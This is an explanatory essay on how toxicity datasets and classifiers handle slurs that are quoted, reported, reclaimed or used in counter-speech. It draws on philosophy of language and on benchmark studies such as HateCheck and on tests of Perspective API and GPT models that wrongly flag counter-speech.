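# Use, mention, quotation and reclaimed slurs in toxicity annotation

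## How a comment gets a toxicity label

Toxicity annotation means reading short texts, usually social media posts or comments under articles, and marking the abusive ones. Most annotators are people, though language models now do a growing share of the work. Researchers and companies gather the labels into datasets and train software on them. Websites use that software to hide comments or send them to a moderator, and AI developers use it to clean language models' training text.

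Slurs cause much of the difficulty in labeling comments for toxicity. A slur is a word that conventionally insults people for belonging to a social group, so its presence in a comment is a good reason to suspect abuse. But people also repeat slurs when they report abuse or object to it, and some members of the insulted group say them to each other fondly. In the seven sentences below, the f-word is the slur for gay men, not the common profanity.

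- Attack: "Nobody wants you here, f-word."
- Direct quotation: "His exact words were 'I don't serve f-words.'"
- Victim's report: "Two men called me an f-word on the bus last night."
- Counter-speech, which answers or opposes hateful speech: "Stop calling people f-words. It's a slur."
- In-group greeting, from a gay man to his friends: "Happy Pride, f-words, I love you all."
- Remark about the word's history: "F-word meant a bundle of sticks long before it meant a gay man."
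- Innocent homonym (the word is also the name of a British meatball): "The pub does f-words and peas on Thursdays."

Only the attack demeans anybody, so a label meant to find abuse should separate it from the other six. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, makes much the same distinction. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) lists 144 sentences that express hate with a slur, and the correct answer for all of them is "hateful". The correct answer is "non-hateful" for 30 sentences with homonyms of slurs, 81 with reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves for pride or closeness) and 173 that quote hate to denounce it.

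The greeting and the quotation are harder to label than they look. The greeting is affectionate because of who is speaking, and a stranger could shout the same words at a Pride march as abuse. In the quotation and the remark about history, the writer mentions the word, as philosophers put it, instead of using it to describe someone. That alone doesn't settle what he means by repeating it, because a person can quote an insult he agrees with.

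A gay man may wince at the story about the bus even though its author demeans no one. The annotation instructions in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) warn that "derogatory" and "offensive" are not synonyms, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) explains that derogation concerns the person who produces the content. Both add that in-group speakers can say derogatory things too.

These harmless cases are not rare. In *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) collected 39,811 Reddit comments containing one of three slurs. Their annotators labeled 20,531 (about 52%) as derogatory. Another 16,729 were quotations, recollections, discussion, counter-speech or sarcasm. Homonyms made up 1,998, nearly all of them from a slur for transgender people that is also short for a car's transmission, and only 553 were reclaimed uses.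 The proportions would differ elsewhere, since Kurrek and colleagues deliberately sampled both communities that support the targeted groups and hostile ones.

### One tweet through the pipeline

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) describes each step in building an influential dataset. One tweet in the dataset is counter-speech. Its author asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" Washington football team, whose name at the time was a slur for Native Americans, and added a hashtag demanding a new name.

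Researchers first collect comments, usually by keyword search because abuse is a small share of what people post. Davidson and colleagues searched for terms from Hatebase, a list of hateful terms compiled by internet users, and found tweets from 33,458 Twitter users. They downloaded those users' timelines, 85.4 million tweets in all, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a term from the list. The football tweet was presumably included because of the team's name.

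Annotators then receive the annotation guideline, which contains written definitions, examples and questions. For example, workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower had to sort each tweet into hate speech, offensive language or neither. They got a definition of hate speech and a paragraph explaining it. They also got instructions to think about context and a warning that a word, however offensive, does not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

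At least three workers read each tweet, and the majority answer became the gold label, which later users of the data treat as correct. Most workers labeled the football tweet hate speech. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed such tweets and picked out hateful-looking words.

A majority vote also doesn't record how much the annotators disagreed. Most workers chose hate speech for 5% of the tweets, but they were unanimous for only 1.3%, so roughly three out of four "hate speech" labels had at least one dissenter. TensorFlow's catalogue describes the same practice in a set of Wikipedia comments from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Each comment is labelled 0 or 1 depending on whether most annotators rated it toxic, so a comment gets the same label from a bare majority as from a unanimous vote.

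Finally, the researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from the labelled texts to predict the label of a new one. The 2017 classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each feature of a text a numerical weight and adds up the weights. Its features were mostly words and short phrases, with some measures of grammar, readability and sentiment. It predicted "offensive" for the football tweet, which was milder than the gold label but still wrong on a fair reading. Most newer classifiers are neural networks, but they are also trained to reproduce the gold labels.

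Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, had people label just over 100,000 Wikipedia comments for personal attacks, then used a classifier trained on those labels to label another 63 million. When the annotator is itself a language model, the prompt serves as the guideline. In one prompt from *Policy Over Purpose*, the model receives a text and a slur and must classify the use as "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with neither word defined. Another prompt includes definitions.

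### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

Whether a label is wrong depends partly on what the annotators had to decide, and the big datasets ask different things.

Davidson and colleagues define hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that its author intends to be derogatory, humiliating or insulting to the group's members. They classify language as offensive, but not hate speech, when it contains words that many people find highly offensive but that speakers use in ways that don't meet this definition, such as when quoting rap lyrics. They also include teenagers' use of homophobic slurs while playing video games in this category, which not everyone would accept.

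Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The comment doesn't have to involve a social group, so "You're an idiot, stop posting" is toxic by this definition but isn't hate speech. The reverse can also happen, at least in practice. Davidson and colleagues quote a tweet saying that anyone who is not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States. It contains no slur or swear word, and their classifier labeled it neither hateful nor offensive.

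The published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the annotation scheme behind the tool required only one of these conditions. Conversation AI, the research initiative that created the tool's models, likewise describes scoring comments by their similarity to those that people have called toxic "or" likely to make them leave. The bus victim's story is not rude, so the published definition excludes it, but an annotator who thinks it might upset someone enough to leave can still follow the scheme and call it toxic.

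Even the link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also found studies that report toxicity scores as a measure of hate speech or political incivility without mentioning that these are different things.

### Perspective API

Perspective API is a free online service that scores comments, and for most of a decade it was the standard tool for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw develops it with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. A website sends in a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It can also request scores for other attributes, such as insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks. The service launched in 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, with the New York Times among its users. Hartmann and colleagues counted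 241 research papers that use or study it.

A score of 0.8 reflects the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, on the assumption that half of all comments are. It does not mean that the comment is very toxic, or that 80% of annotators would object to it. To get a yes or no, users pick a threshold, such as 0.7, and often don't report it. The service scores only the first 501 characters of the text and has no information about who is speaking to whom, so it must give the Pride greeting the same score whether a friend or a heckler wrote it. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models, with a later version, the number of openings labeled toxic fell by 49%.

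Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not directly help users move to another service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that others can keep studying them.

The labels will remain in use after the service ends. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author meant. Newer moderation models such as Llama Guard accept a written policy along with the text, so whoever writes the policy chooses the definition of toxicity.

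### How researchers score labels and classifiers

Suppose a classifier reads 100 comments whose gold labels are known. The counts below are invented.

| Gold label | Classifier: hateful | Classifier: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless, contains a slur | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless, no slur | 4 | 66 | 70 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of hateful comments that the classifier catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it wrongly flags, here 12 of 80, or 15%. Among harmless comments that contain slurs, however, it wrongly flags 8 of 10, or 80%. Researchers interested in quotation or reclaimed slurs therefore report the false positive rate for those texts separately. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, compute this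 rate on counter-speech and treat it as a rate of censorship.

F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged comments that are hateful (here 15 of 27, or 56%). It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors, which here is 30 / (30 + 12 + 5), or 0.64. The same calculation for the harmless class gives 0.89. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.76, so a small class counts as much as a large one.

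Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for their classifier. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. Macro F1 therefore could not have exceeded 0.84, even with perfect scores on the other two classes. The overall F1 was high because about three quarters of the tweets were "offensive", and the classifier handled those well.

All of these measures treat the gold label as correct. If most annotators mark the story about the bus as hateful, a classifier that flags it scores a true positive, and a better classifier that doesn't flag it scores a false negative.

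Krippendorff's alpha measures something else, the agreement among annotators. The formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

where the expected disagreement is what one would get by shuffling all the labels at random among the comments. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Say two annotators read 100 comments. Both mark 4 as toxic, both pass 88, and they split on 8. They agree 92% of the time, which sounds excellent. But only 16 of their 200 labels are "toxic", so two labels drawn at random would differ just 14.8% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.148, or about 0.46.

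Real figures are often in that range. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports an alpha of 0.53 among students marking personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and 0.45 for the original annotation by Wulczyn and colleagues. The project that labelled the football tweet had an agreement score of 92%, but that score came from CrowdFlower and is not an alpha. Even a high alpha would not have meant that the tweet was labelled correctly, since annotators who all make the same mistake agree with one another.

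## Using, mentioning and quoting a slur

A speaker uses a word when he talks about the world with it, and mentions the word when he talks about the word itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the difference with the name Jim. "Jim went to Paris" is about a man, and "'Jim' has three letters" is about his name. In the same way, "Dan is an f-word" is about Dan, and "'F-word' is a slur for gay men" is about a word. (The examples only work if the reader imagines the real slur in place of "f-word".)

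Most people immediately see the difference between using a word and mentioning it, but philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Quotation marks can't define mention, for instance, because people also mention words in speech, which has no quotation marks.

The logician W. V. O. Quine suggested in 1940 that a quotation works like one long word whose parts have no meaning, though scholars dispute whether he really held this view. In "'Cicero' has six letters", he wrote, the man's name matters no more than the verb "let" inside "letters". If so, a quoted slur should be as harmless as the "hell" in "shell". The usual objection is that people understand quotations of symbols they have never seen, which they couldn't do if every quotation were a new word to learn. Quine also compared a quotation to a hieroglyph, which picks out its object "by picturing it". Nobody has worked out this comparison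 in much detail, but it fits slurs better, since a picture of a slur still shows the reader the slur.

### Wilson's definition and the "that word" test

Shomir Wilson, a computer scientist, wanted to collect mentions from ordinary text, so he needed a definition that worked beyond philosophy examples. *Distinguishing Use and Mention in Natural Language* (Wilson, 2010) counts an expression as a mention if it "refers to a property of the token", where the token is the expression as it appears in the sentence. Gligorić and colleagues adopt this definition for counter-speech. Taken literally, the definition is slightly inaccurate, because in "'F-word' is a noun" the word refers to itself, and the rest of the sentence supplies the property.

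*The Creation of a Corpus of English Metalanguage* (Wilson, 2012) gives a better definition of mention. A writer mentions an expression if he produces it "to draw attention to a property" of that occurrence or of the expression in general. The property can be its spelling, sound, meaning or connotation. It can also be the expression's original source, so the definition covers quotations.

Wilson briefly tried to train annotators on the definition and failed, so he wrote a test for them. The annotator replaces the expression with "that word", "that name" or a similar phrase, and if the meaning stays the same, the expression is being mentioned. "That word meant a bundle of sticks long before it meant a gay man" keeps its meaning, so the remark about history is a mention. The bus victim's report, "Two men called me that name", and the objection "Stop calling people that name" are mentions for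 the same reason. But "Nobody wants you here, that word" and "Happy Pride, that word" are nonsense, so the attack and the greeting are both uses. The man who wrote the greeting demeans nobody, so annotators can't assume that every use is abusive.

Wilson and three other expert annotators labelled the same 100 candidates from Wikipedia. When they judged whether each was a mention, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.74. (Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement.) The average fell to 0.61 when they also had to say what kind of mention it was. Kappa was only 0.09 for the leftover category, which consisted mostly of words that somebody had spoken or written, but this is weak evidence because it comes from four examples in a category that Wilson left vague on purpose. Reported speech is the kind of mention that matters most for abuse, and this study doesn't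 show that annotators recognise it reliably.

Wikipedia is also an easy place to look for mentions, because its editors often put them in italics or quotation marks. Wilson rejected discussion boards because their users don't do so consistently. Even on Wikipedia the marks were a poor guide, since only 629 (about a quarter) of the 2,393 highlighted expressions he gathered near words such as "call" or "term" were mentions.

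### Five ways to repeat a slur

Suppose Ray tells a friend, "Dan is an f-word." The friend can pass this on in several ways.

| Form | What the friend writes | Is the slur used or mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | Ray said, "Dan is an f-word." | Mentioned |
| Indirect report | Ray said that Dan is an f-word. | Used, by Wilson's test |
| Mixed quotation | Ray said that Dan is "an f-word". | Both |
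| Scare quotes | Ray's "f-word" neighbour is having a party. | Disputed |
| Talk about the word | "F-word" is what Ray calls gay men. | Mentioned |

A direct quotation has to keep the speaker's words. If the friend replaced the slur with "gay man" inside the quotation marks, he would be misreporting Ray. He therefore has a reason to repeat the slur that has nothing to do with his opinion of gay men.

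An indirect report gives the friend more freedom over his wording. He could have written "Ray insulted Dan for being gay", so he may have chosen the slur to stay close to Ray's words, or because he talks that way himself. Capone treats this as a question of who is responsible for the slur when a sentence has more than one voice, and the grammar alone doesn't answer it. Wilson's test classes the indirect report as use, because "Ray said that f-words shouldn't teach" becomes "Ray said that that word shouldn't teach", which is nonsense. Wilson (2011), in *A Computational Theory of the Use-Mention Distinction in Natural Language*, accordingly excludes paraphrases from his definition, even though they report what somebody said. An annotation guideline that excused only mentions would not excuse the friend's report, however much he disliked Ray's opinion.

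Mixed quotation is common in newspapers. The writer uses the quoted words to explain what the speaker claimed and also mentions them as the speaker's own, but they needn't be the speaker's exact words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of writing that, for Kant, concepts without intuition "are empty", although Kant wrote in German. Someone who translates a foreign slur this way has to choose an English one, and that choice partly determines how strong the insult is. But when a journalist quotes Alan Greenspan as saying that an agreement was "quite a surprise to both of us", no reader thinks that "us" includes the journalist. For similar reasons, readers may well attribute the contempt in "an f-word" to Ray.

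Writers use scare quotes to distance themselves from a word without quoting anyone in particular. An older journalist might put "sexting" in quotation marks because it isn't a word he would choose. The friend who writes about Ray's "f-word" neighbour could be mocking Ray's vocabulary, but he also uses the slur to refer to Dan, when he could have used Dan's name. Some people also use quotation marks for emphasis, as in the warning *Do not "eat"!* on a packet in a shoebox.

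Gligorić and colleagues note that people who write counter-speech online frequently leave out quotation marks. Without them, "he said f-words ruin everything" could be a direct quotation or an indirect report, so by Wilson's test the same string could be a mention or a use. Wilson did not try to detect partial quotations automatically, because without the marks it may be impossible to tell where one begins.

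Gligorić and colleagues apply the word "mention" more widely than Wilson's test allows. One of their examples is a sentence that traces the claim that Jews are born greedy to medieval stereotypes. It contains no slur, and its author is discussing the claim more than its wording. The wider use is sensible for annotation, since an author can reject a hateful claim as well as a hateful word, but it means that a "mention" label may not mean the same thing in two datasets.

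### What a slur adds to a sentence

Why a slur would insult anyone when the speaker is only reporting it depends on what the slur contributes to the sentence. The slur might change the truth-conditional content, which is what must be the case for the sentence to be true. Or it might add only tone, an attitude the sentence conveys that doesn't affect whether it is true.

The logician Gottlob Frege called a word's tone its "colouring". "That dog howled all night" and "That cur howled all night" are true in the same circumstances, but a speaker who says "cur" also shows contempt for the dog. Applied to slurs, Frege's idea implies that "Dan is an f-word" is true if Dan is gay, and that the contempt is colouring.

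Many people would hesitate to call that sentence true. The philosopher Christopher Hom explains why with a theory he first developed for racial slurs. He argues that the derogation is part of a slur's truth-conditional content, and that bigoted institutions and stereotypes determine what the derogation is. On this view, calling Dan an f-word is roughly saying that he deserves mistreatment because he is gay. Nobody deserves that, so the slur applies to nobody and the sentence is false.

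Expressivists return to the idea of a separate attitude and give it a bigger role. The linguist Christopher Potts treats expressive meaning as a second layer that a speaker conveys alongside his claim. Someone who says "I didn't see the damn dog" denies seeing it but doesn't deny being annoyed with it. The philosopher Robin Jeshion applies expressivism to slurs. In her view, a slur picks out a group, expresses contempt for its members, and presents their membership as what fundamentally defines them as people.

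Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore reject all these explanations. They hold that slurs are prohibited words, and that saying one offends people who care about the prohibition, whatever the word means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* calls theories "deflationism" if they hold that slurs have no special derogatory content, and calls the rest "content theories".

The theories make different predictions about embedded slurs, those inside a larger construction.

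| Theory | "Dan is not an f-word." | "Ray said that Dan is an f-word." | "Ray said, 'Dan is an f-word.'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's colouring | The contempt remains | The contempt is probably the reporter's, who chose the word | The contempt is Ray's |
| Hom | The speaker denies the derogatory claim, so he does not derogate | The reporter attributes the derogatory claim to Ray | The reporter only displays Ray's words |
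| Potts and Jeshion | The contempt remains | The contempt is normally the reporter's, but context can make it Ray's | The contempt is Ray's |
| Anderson and Lepore | The speaker breaks the prohibition | The reporter breaks the prohibition | The reporter breaks the prohibition, unless it has an exception for quotation |

Some negated sentences are awkward for Hom's theory. "Dan is not an f-word, he has a wife" sounds as contemptuous of gay men as the sentence it denies. But "Dan is not an f-word, he's gay" sounds like a defence of gay men, and Hom's theory explains this well, since the speaker accepts that Dan is gay and rejects the rest of the slur's meaning. An expressivist can reply that this speaker is mentioning the word and means "Don't call him that." That is plausible, but it means that a negated slur can be a use or a mention depending on how the sentence continues.

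Anderson and Lepore argue that quotation is a problem for the content theories. If slurs offended people because of their derogatory meaning, they reason, a slur should not offend when a speaker quotes it and so doesn't express that meaning. But quoted slurs do offend people. *Offending by mentioning*, forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, takes up this argument. Defenders of content theories reply that Anderson and Lepore move from offence to derogation without saying so. A reader can take offence at a quoted slur even if the person quoting it derogates no one.

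People seem to ban slurs because there is something wrong with them, so prohibition doesn't easily explain what is wrong. A ban alone also doesn't distinguish slurs from swear words. A swear word at a funeral may shock people, but they don't usually conclude that the speaker despises anyone.

Lepore continues to argue, in the article *Inflammatory Language*, that neither an indirect report nor an "if" clause blocks a slur's power to offend. His examples use "mudblood", an insult for wizards with non-wizard parents in the Harry Potter books. In a book of the same title, he and Una Stojnić attribute the effect to a slur's articulation, the way it sounds or looks. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, answers that an articulation offends because people recognise it as a particular word. She argues that this better explains what happens when people mishear or mispronounce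 a slur, and how a word can become a slur or stop being one. The difference matters for innocent homonyms, such as a dish on a pub menu whose name sounds like a slur. If Antony is right, someone who flinches at the menu has mistaken one word for another and should stop minding once he understands that the word names a dish.

### How offensive people find a reported slur

Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019), in *How bad is it to report a slur?*, tested some of these predictions on ordinary readers. They compared slurs with insults that target no social group, and measured how offensive people found them on their own, in a sentence of the form "X is a P", and in an indirect report of the form "Y said that X is a P".

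In *How bad is it to report a slur?*, people found slurs more offensive than other insults when the words appeared in isolation. Put into an "X is a P" sentence, slurs became less offensive than they were alone, while other insults became more offensive. Cepollaro and her co-authors attribute this to what a reader can learn from the word alone. A reader learns very little from an insult such as "idiot" until the writer applies it to somebody, but a slur already targets a group when it stands alone. They think this fits hybrid theories, in which a slur describes a group and also conveys a negative attitude to it, for example as something the speaker takes for granted. They consider it harder to reconcile with expressivism.

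In their second study, people found both slurs and insults less offensive in an indirect report than in the original sentence, but still offensive. Cepollaro and colleagues count this against Anderson and Lepore, on whose account the reporter breaks a prohibition just as Ray does. They think it also challenges the rival theories, which have to explain why some offence remains.

This is good evidence against a prohibition that makes every occurrence of a slur equally bad. It is weaker evidence against prohibition in general, because communities often treat some breaches of a rule as less serious than others. The remaining offence also does not show that the person reporting the slur derogated anybody. The participants judged offensiveness, and a content theorist could accept all their judgements and attribute the remaining offence to the unpleasantness of reading the word.

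*Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with Italian slurs and other insults, included quotation marks. It compared a plain sentence with a direct quotation, a mixed quotation and an indirect report of it. People found all three reports less offensive than the plain sentence, but still offensive. They found the indirect report worse than the direct quotation for slurs, but not for other insults. Cepollaro and colleagues hypothesize that speakers put quotation marks around slurs to show that they don't talk that way themselves. If so, leaving the marks out removes a signal that readers expect.

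These results matter for the wording of annotation guidelines. An annotator asked to rate how offensive a comment is can honestly rate the bus victim's report above zero, because most readers apparently would. He has not confused use with mention, because he was not asked whether the victim was insulting anyone.

### Should a mention ever count as toxic?

The case for leaving mentions unflagged is a short argument:

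- A toxicity label should mark derogation.
- Someone who only mentions a slur does not derogate anyone.
- Therefore annotators should not label the mention of a slur as toxic.

The conclusion follows only if the label marks derogation and nothing else. Existing toxicity labels don't do this. Under Perspective API's annotation scheme, for example, a comment counts as toxic if it might drive a reader away. That premise is therefore a proposal for a better label, which a website can reject.

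The best reason to accept it is that removing a comment as toxic treats its author as an abuser, which is unjust if the author was reporting abuse. Derogation is also something people do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the noun "slur", a kind of word, from the verb "to slur", an action a person can perform without words. Moderators who want to stop the action need to do more than find the word. This reasoning has less force where removal accuses nobody. For example, the owner of a children's site may want to keep the f-word off the page no matter who wrote it or why.

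If mention is whatever passes Wilson's "that word" test, then people can derogate by mentioning a slur, which makes the claim about mention less secure than it looks. Suppose a colleague emails Dan every morning with the message "Reminder: Ray called you an f-word." The slur passes the test each time, but by Friday the colleague is plainly harassing Dan. Or suppose someone posts, "My grandfather used to say, 'Never trust an f-word.' Wise man." The quotation may be accurate, but by adding "Wise man" the poster endorses the insult.

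Perhaps the word "only" excludes these cases, so that someone "only" mentions a slur if he mentions it without derogating anyone. The premise is then true by definition, but it doesn't help annotators, who would have to decide whether a writer derogates anyone before they could apply it. The argument does support the more modest rule that mentioning a slur is not enough by itself to justify the label. Under this rule, annotators should look for something else demeaning in the comment, such as an endorsement or a person whom the writer is taunting.

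Gratuitous quotations are harder to judge. A commenter discussing whether newspapers should print the slur might write it out in full six times, when "the f-word" would have done just as well. He may enjoy having an excuse to use it, or he may never have thought about his gay readers. An annotator who sees one comment usually can't tell whether it shows contempt or thoughtlessness. The repetition is weak evidence of derogation.

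If Anderson and Lepore are right that the prohibition covers quotation too, the bus victim breaks it when he repeats what the men called him. But breaking a rule about a word is different from demeaning a person. A teacher who reads a slur aloud from a novel may violate the school's policy without insulting anyone in the class. So their theory can explain why quoted slurs offend without implying that the victim derogates anyone.

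A site can enforce a ban on slurs for its own sake, and it doesn't need annotators to interpret anything, since a word list will find most slurs that are written out in full. The ban matters little to users where "f-word" would serve as well. It matters more in testimony, journalism and legal documents, which Gligorić and colleagues list among the places where people need to repeat harmful language. A reader who doesn't know exactly what the men on the bus shouted can't judge how serious it was.

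The objection based on readers' feelings is stronger, because reported slurs still offended people in both the 2019 study and the follow-up. The main reply is that derogation and distress are different properties, so they need separate labels. Derogation can also occur with very little distress, as when a writer demeans a group with a coded insult that most of its members don't recognise.

The labels would require different evidence. More context can help annotators judge whether the author derogates anyone. Distress depends on the reader, and each annotator can report only their own, so a distress label from straight annotators is weak evidence of how gay readers feel.

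Even with separate labels, a site's owner still has to decide what to do with each kind of comment. If quoted slurs fill a discussion and drive gay users away, the owner has a reason to act even though nobody has insulted them. But deleting whatever upsets readers would also remove a lot of testimony from people the slurs target. The owner could instead remove derogatory comments and blur those that are only distressing, so the story about the bus stays up and readers can choose whether to see the word.

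## Quoted abuse and counter-speech mistaken for abuse

Researchers noticed early on that toxicity classifiers flag people who quote abuse. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) trained several classifiers on 223,549 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected. They combined the classifiers into an ensemble that learns which classifier to rely on for each kind of comment. Its F1 score was just under 0.8 on both datasets. They then read some of its mistakes, including 200 of the 1,581 Wikipedia comments it had wrongly flagged as toxic and all 58 tweets it had wrongly flagged as hate speech.

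Quotations of toxic language, or references to it, appeared in 17% of the Wikipedia errors and 8% of the Twitter errors. One Wikipedia editor wrote, "I deleted the Jews are dumb comment." The editor repeated the abuse only to identify the comment he had removed.

These percentages come from very few texts. The 8% for Twitter is about five tweets. The 17% for Wikipedia could be anywhere from 16 to 34 comments, because van Aken and colleagues thought 53% of the sampled "errors" were actually toxic, and it isn't clear whether they excluded those before calculating the percentage. The percentages also don't measure how often the ensemble wrongly flagged quotations, since nobody counted the quotations it correctly passed.

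They found the same mistake in the gold labels. Among 200 Wikipedia comments that annotators had labelled toxic and the ensemble had classified as non-toxic, they disagreed with the annotators about 23%, often because the commenter was only citing someone else's abuse. One commenter told a colleague that "there is never a reason to refer to another editor as 'an idiot'". The ensemble classified this comment correctly, but the annotators' error lowered its score.

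### HateCheck's denunciations

To measure how often a classifier flags quotations, researchers need a set of quotations with reliable labels. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote one for *HateCheck*. They chose what to test partly by interviewing 21 employees of British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. One interviewee said that people quote someone to call that person out, "but that will get picked up by the system".

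In the test, 173 sentences quote hate to denounce it, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." Another 141 denounce hate without quoting a whole statement, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." Röttger and colleagues gave these sentences to four systems. Two were versions of BERT, a neural network for language, that Röttger and colleagues had trained, one on the tweets from Davidson and colleagues and the other on a larger set of tweets, the Founta dataset. The other two were commercial products, Perspective API (using its score for identity attacks, with a threshold of 0.5) and SiftNinja.

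| System | Flagged when the sentence quotes hate to denounce it | Flagged when it denounces hate without a full quotation | Flagged when the sentence is hateful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, Davidson tweets | 73.4% | 70.9% | 75.5% |
| BERT, Founta tweets | 67.1% | 70.2% | 65.5% |
| Perspective API | 84.4% | 81.6% | 89.5% |
| SiftNinja | 20.2% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

An ideal system would have 0% in the first two columns and 100% in the last. All four systems flagged denunciations about as often as they flagged hate, or more often. SiftNinja did best in the first two columns only because it flagged hardly anything, and it was twice as likely to flag someone objecting to hate as someone expressing it.

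The last column slightly understates how well the systems detect plain hate speech, because some of the hateful sentences are hard to catch, such as those with deliberate misspellings. Perspective flagged 98.6% of the plainly dehumanising sentences, such as "[group] are scum". So adding a denunciation to a hateful sentence probably did lower its score somewhat, but seldom enough to stop Perspective from flagging it.

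The two BERT models and Perspective correctly treated as harmless at least 98% of harmless sentences with ordinary swear words, such as someone wishing to get "the f\*ck out of here". So they had not simply learned to flag bad words, but they still failed to recognise when a quoted insult was harmless. Röttger and colleagues can't tell from the scores whether the training data or the design of the models caused this. The data is a plausible cause, since the first BERT model was trained on the same dataset in which annotators had labelled the football tweet as hate speech.

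*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) includes counter-speech tests in ten languages, which suggests that people can quote an insult to condemn it in all of them. It leaves out homonyms and reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent of the English examples.

### Hateful statements and expert replies

Real counter-speech is usually less formulaic than a HateCheck sentence. Gligorić and colleagues therefore used existing collections of hateful statements, each paired with a reply by a human expert. The reply about Jews and medieval stereotypes is one of these. They added a larger set of pairs about misinformation, mostly on COVID-19 vaccines, with replies written by social media users and recruited participants.

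The replies had to repeat some of the wording they answered to test the use-mention distinction. Across 1,826 pairs of statements and replies, the longest run of words shared by both averaged 3.4 words. Two annotators checked a sample of 160 texts and found that every original statement used the harmful language and every reply mentioned it.

Each language model then did two tasks. In the first, it had to classify a text as use or mention, given a prompt that defined both terms and included a warning that the text might contain hateful language. In the second, it had to decide whether the text was hateful, given a definition of hateful content but no instructions about quotation. The second task is closer to what a moderation system does.

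On the first task, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate, and made the opposite mistake on only 4.4% of the hateful statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo had nearly the reverse pattern, at 6.8% and 20.0%. The phrase "can't tell use from mention" in the paper's title is too strong for these results, since GPT-4's average error rate was 12.2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. But a moderation system that treated a fifth of counter-speech as hate would still be bad.

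The results of the second task, for hate speech, were as follows.

| System | Counter-speech wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, insult | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| RoBERTa hate speech model | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.6% | 13.3% |
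| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-4 had the lowest average of the two error rates. Perspective's insult score flagged less counter-speech, but only because it missed most of the hate too. The ToxiGen model did worse than chance, flagging 24.4% of the counter-speech and only 22.2% of the hateful statements.

The differences among the better models are not reliable. GPT-4's 8.9% error rate is consistent with 8 errors in 90 replies and has a reported margin of 5 percentage points either way, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may be just as good.

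Perspective's identity attack score flagged 21% of these replies but more than 80% of HateCheck's denunciations. Jigsaw may have retrained the model between the tests, and the thresholds may have differed. The texts also differ a lot. A HateCheck sentence often contains a complete hateful statement with a few words of disapproval around it, while an expert usually repeats a phrase and spends the rest of the reply arguing. A false positive rate for counter-speech means little unless one knows how much abuse the counter-speech repeats.

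### Which replies the models got wrong

If models flag counter-speech because they mistake mention for use, the two errors should occur on the same texts. Gligorić and colleagues found that they tend to. On the second task, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had wrongly called uses, compared with 4.5% of those it had correctly called mentions.

Those figures pool hate speech with misinformation, and the misinformation set is much larger. For hate speech alone, GPT-4's rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). GPT-3.5 Instruct's rates were 53.1% and 10.3%, which is a clear link. Even a clear link wouldn't prove that one error causes the other, because a confusing reply might be hard to classify on any task.

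The error rate also varied with the group the reply defended. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of the replies about Jews, 4.8% about Muslims, 1.2% about women and none about disabled people. The rate for people of colour was 9.1%, but this could reflect a single error among 11 texts.

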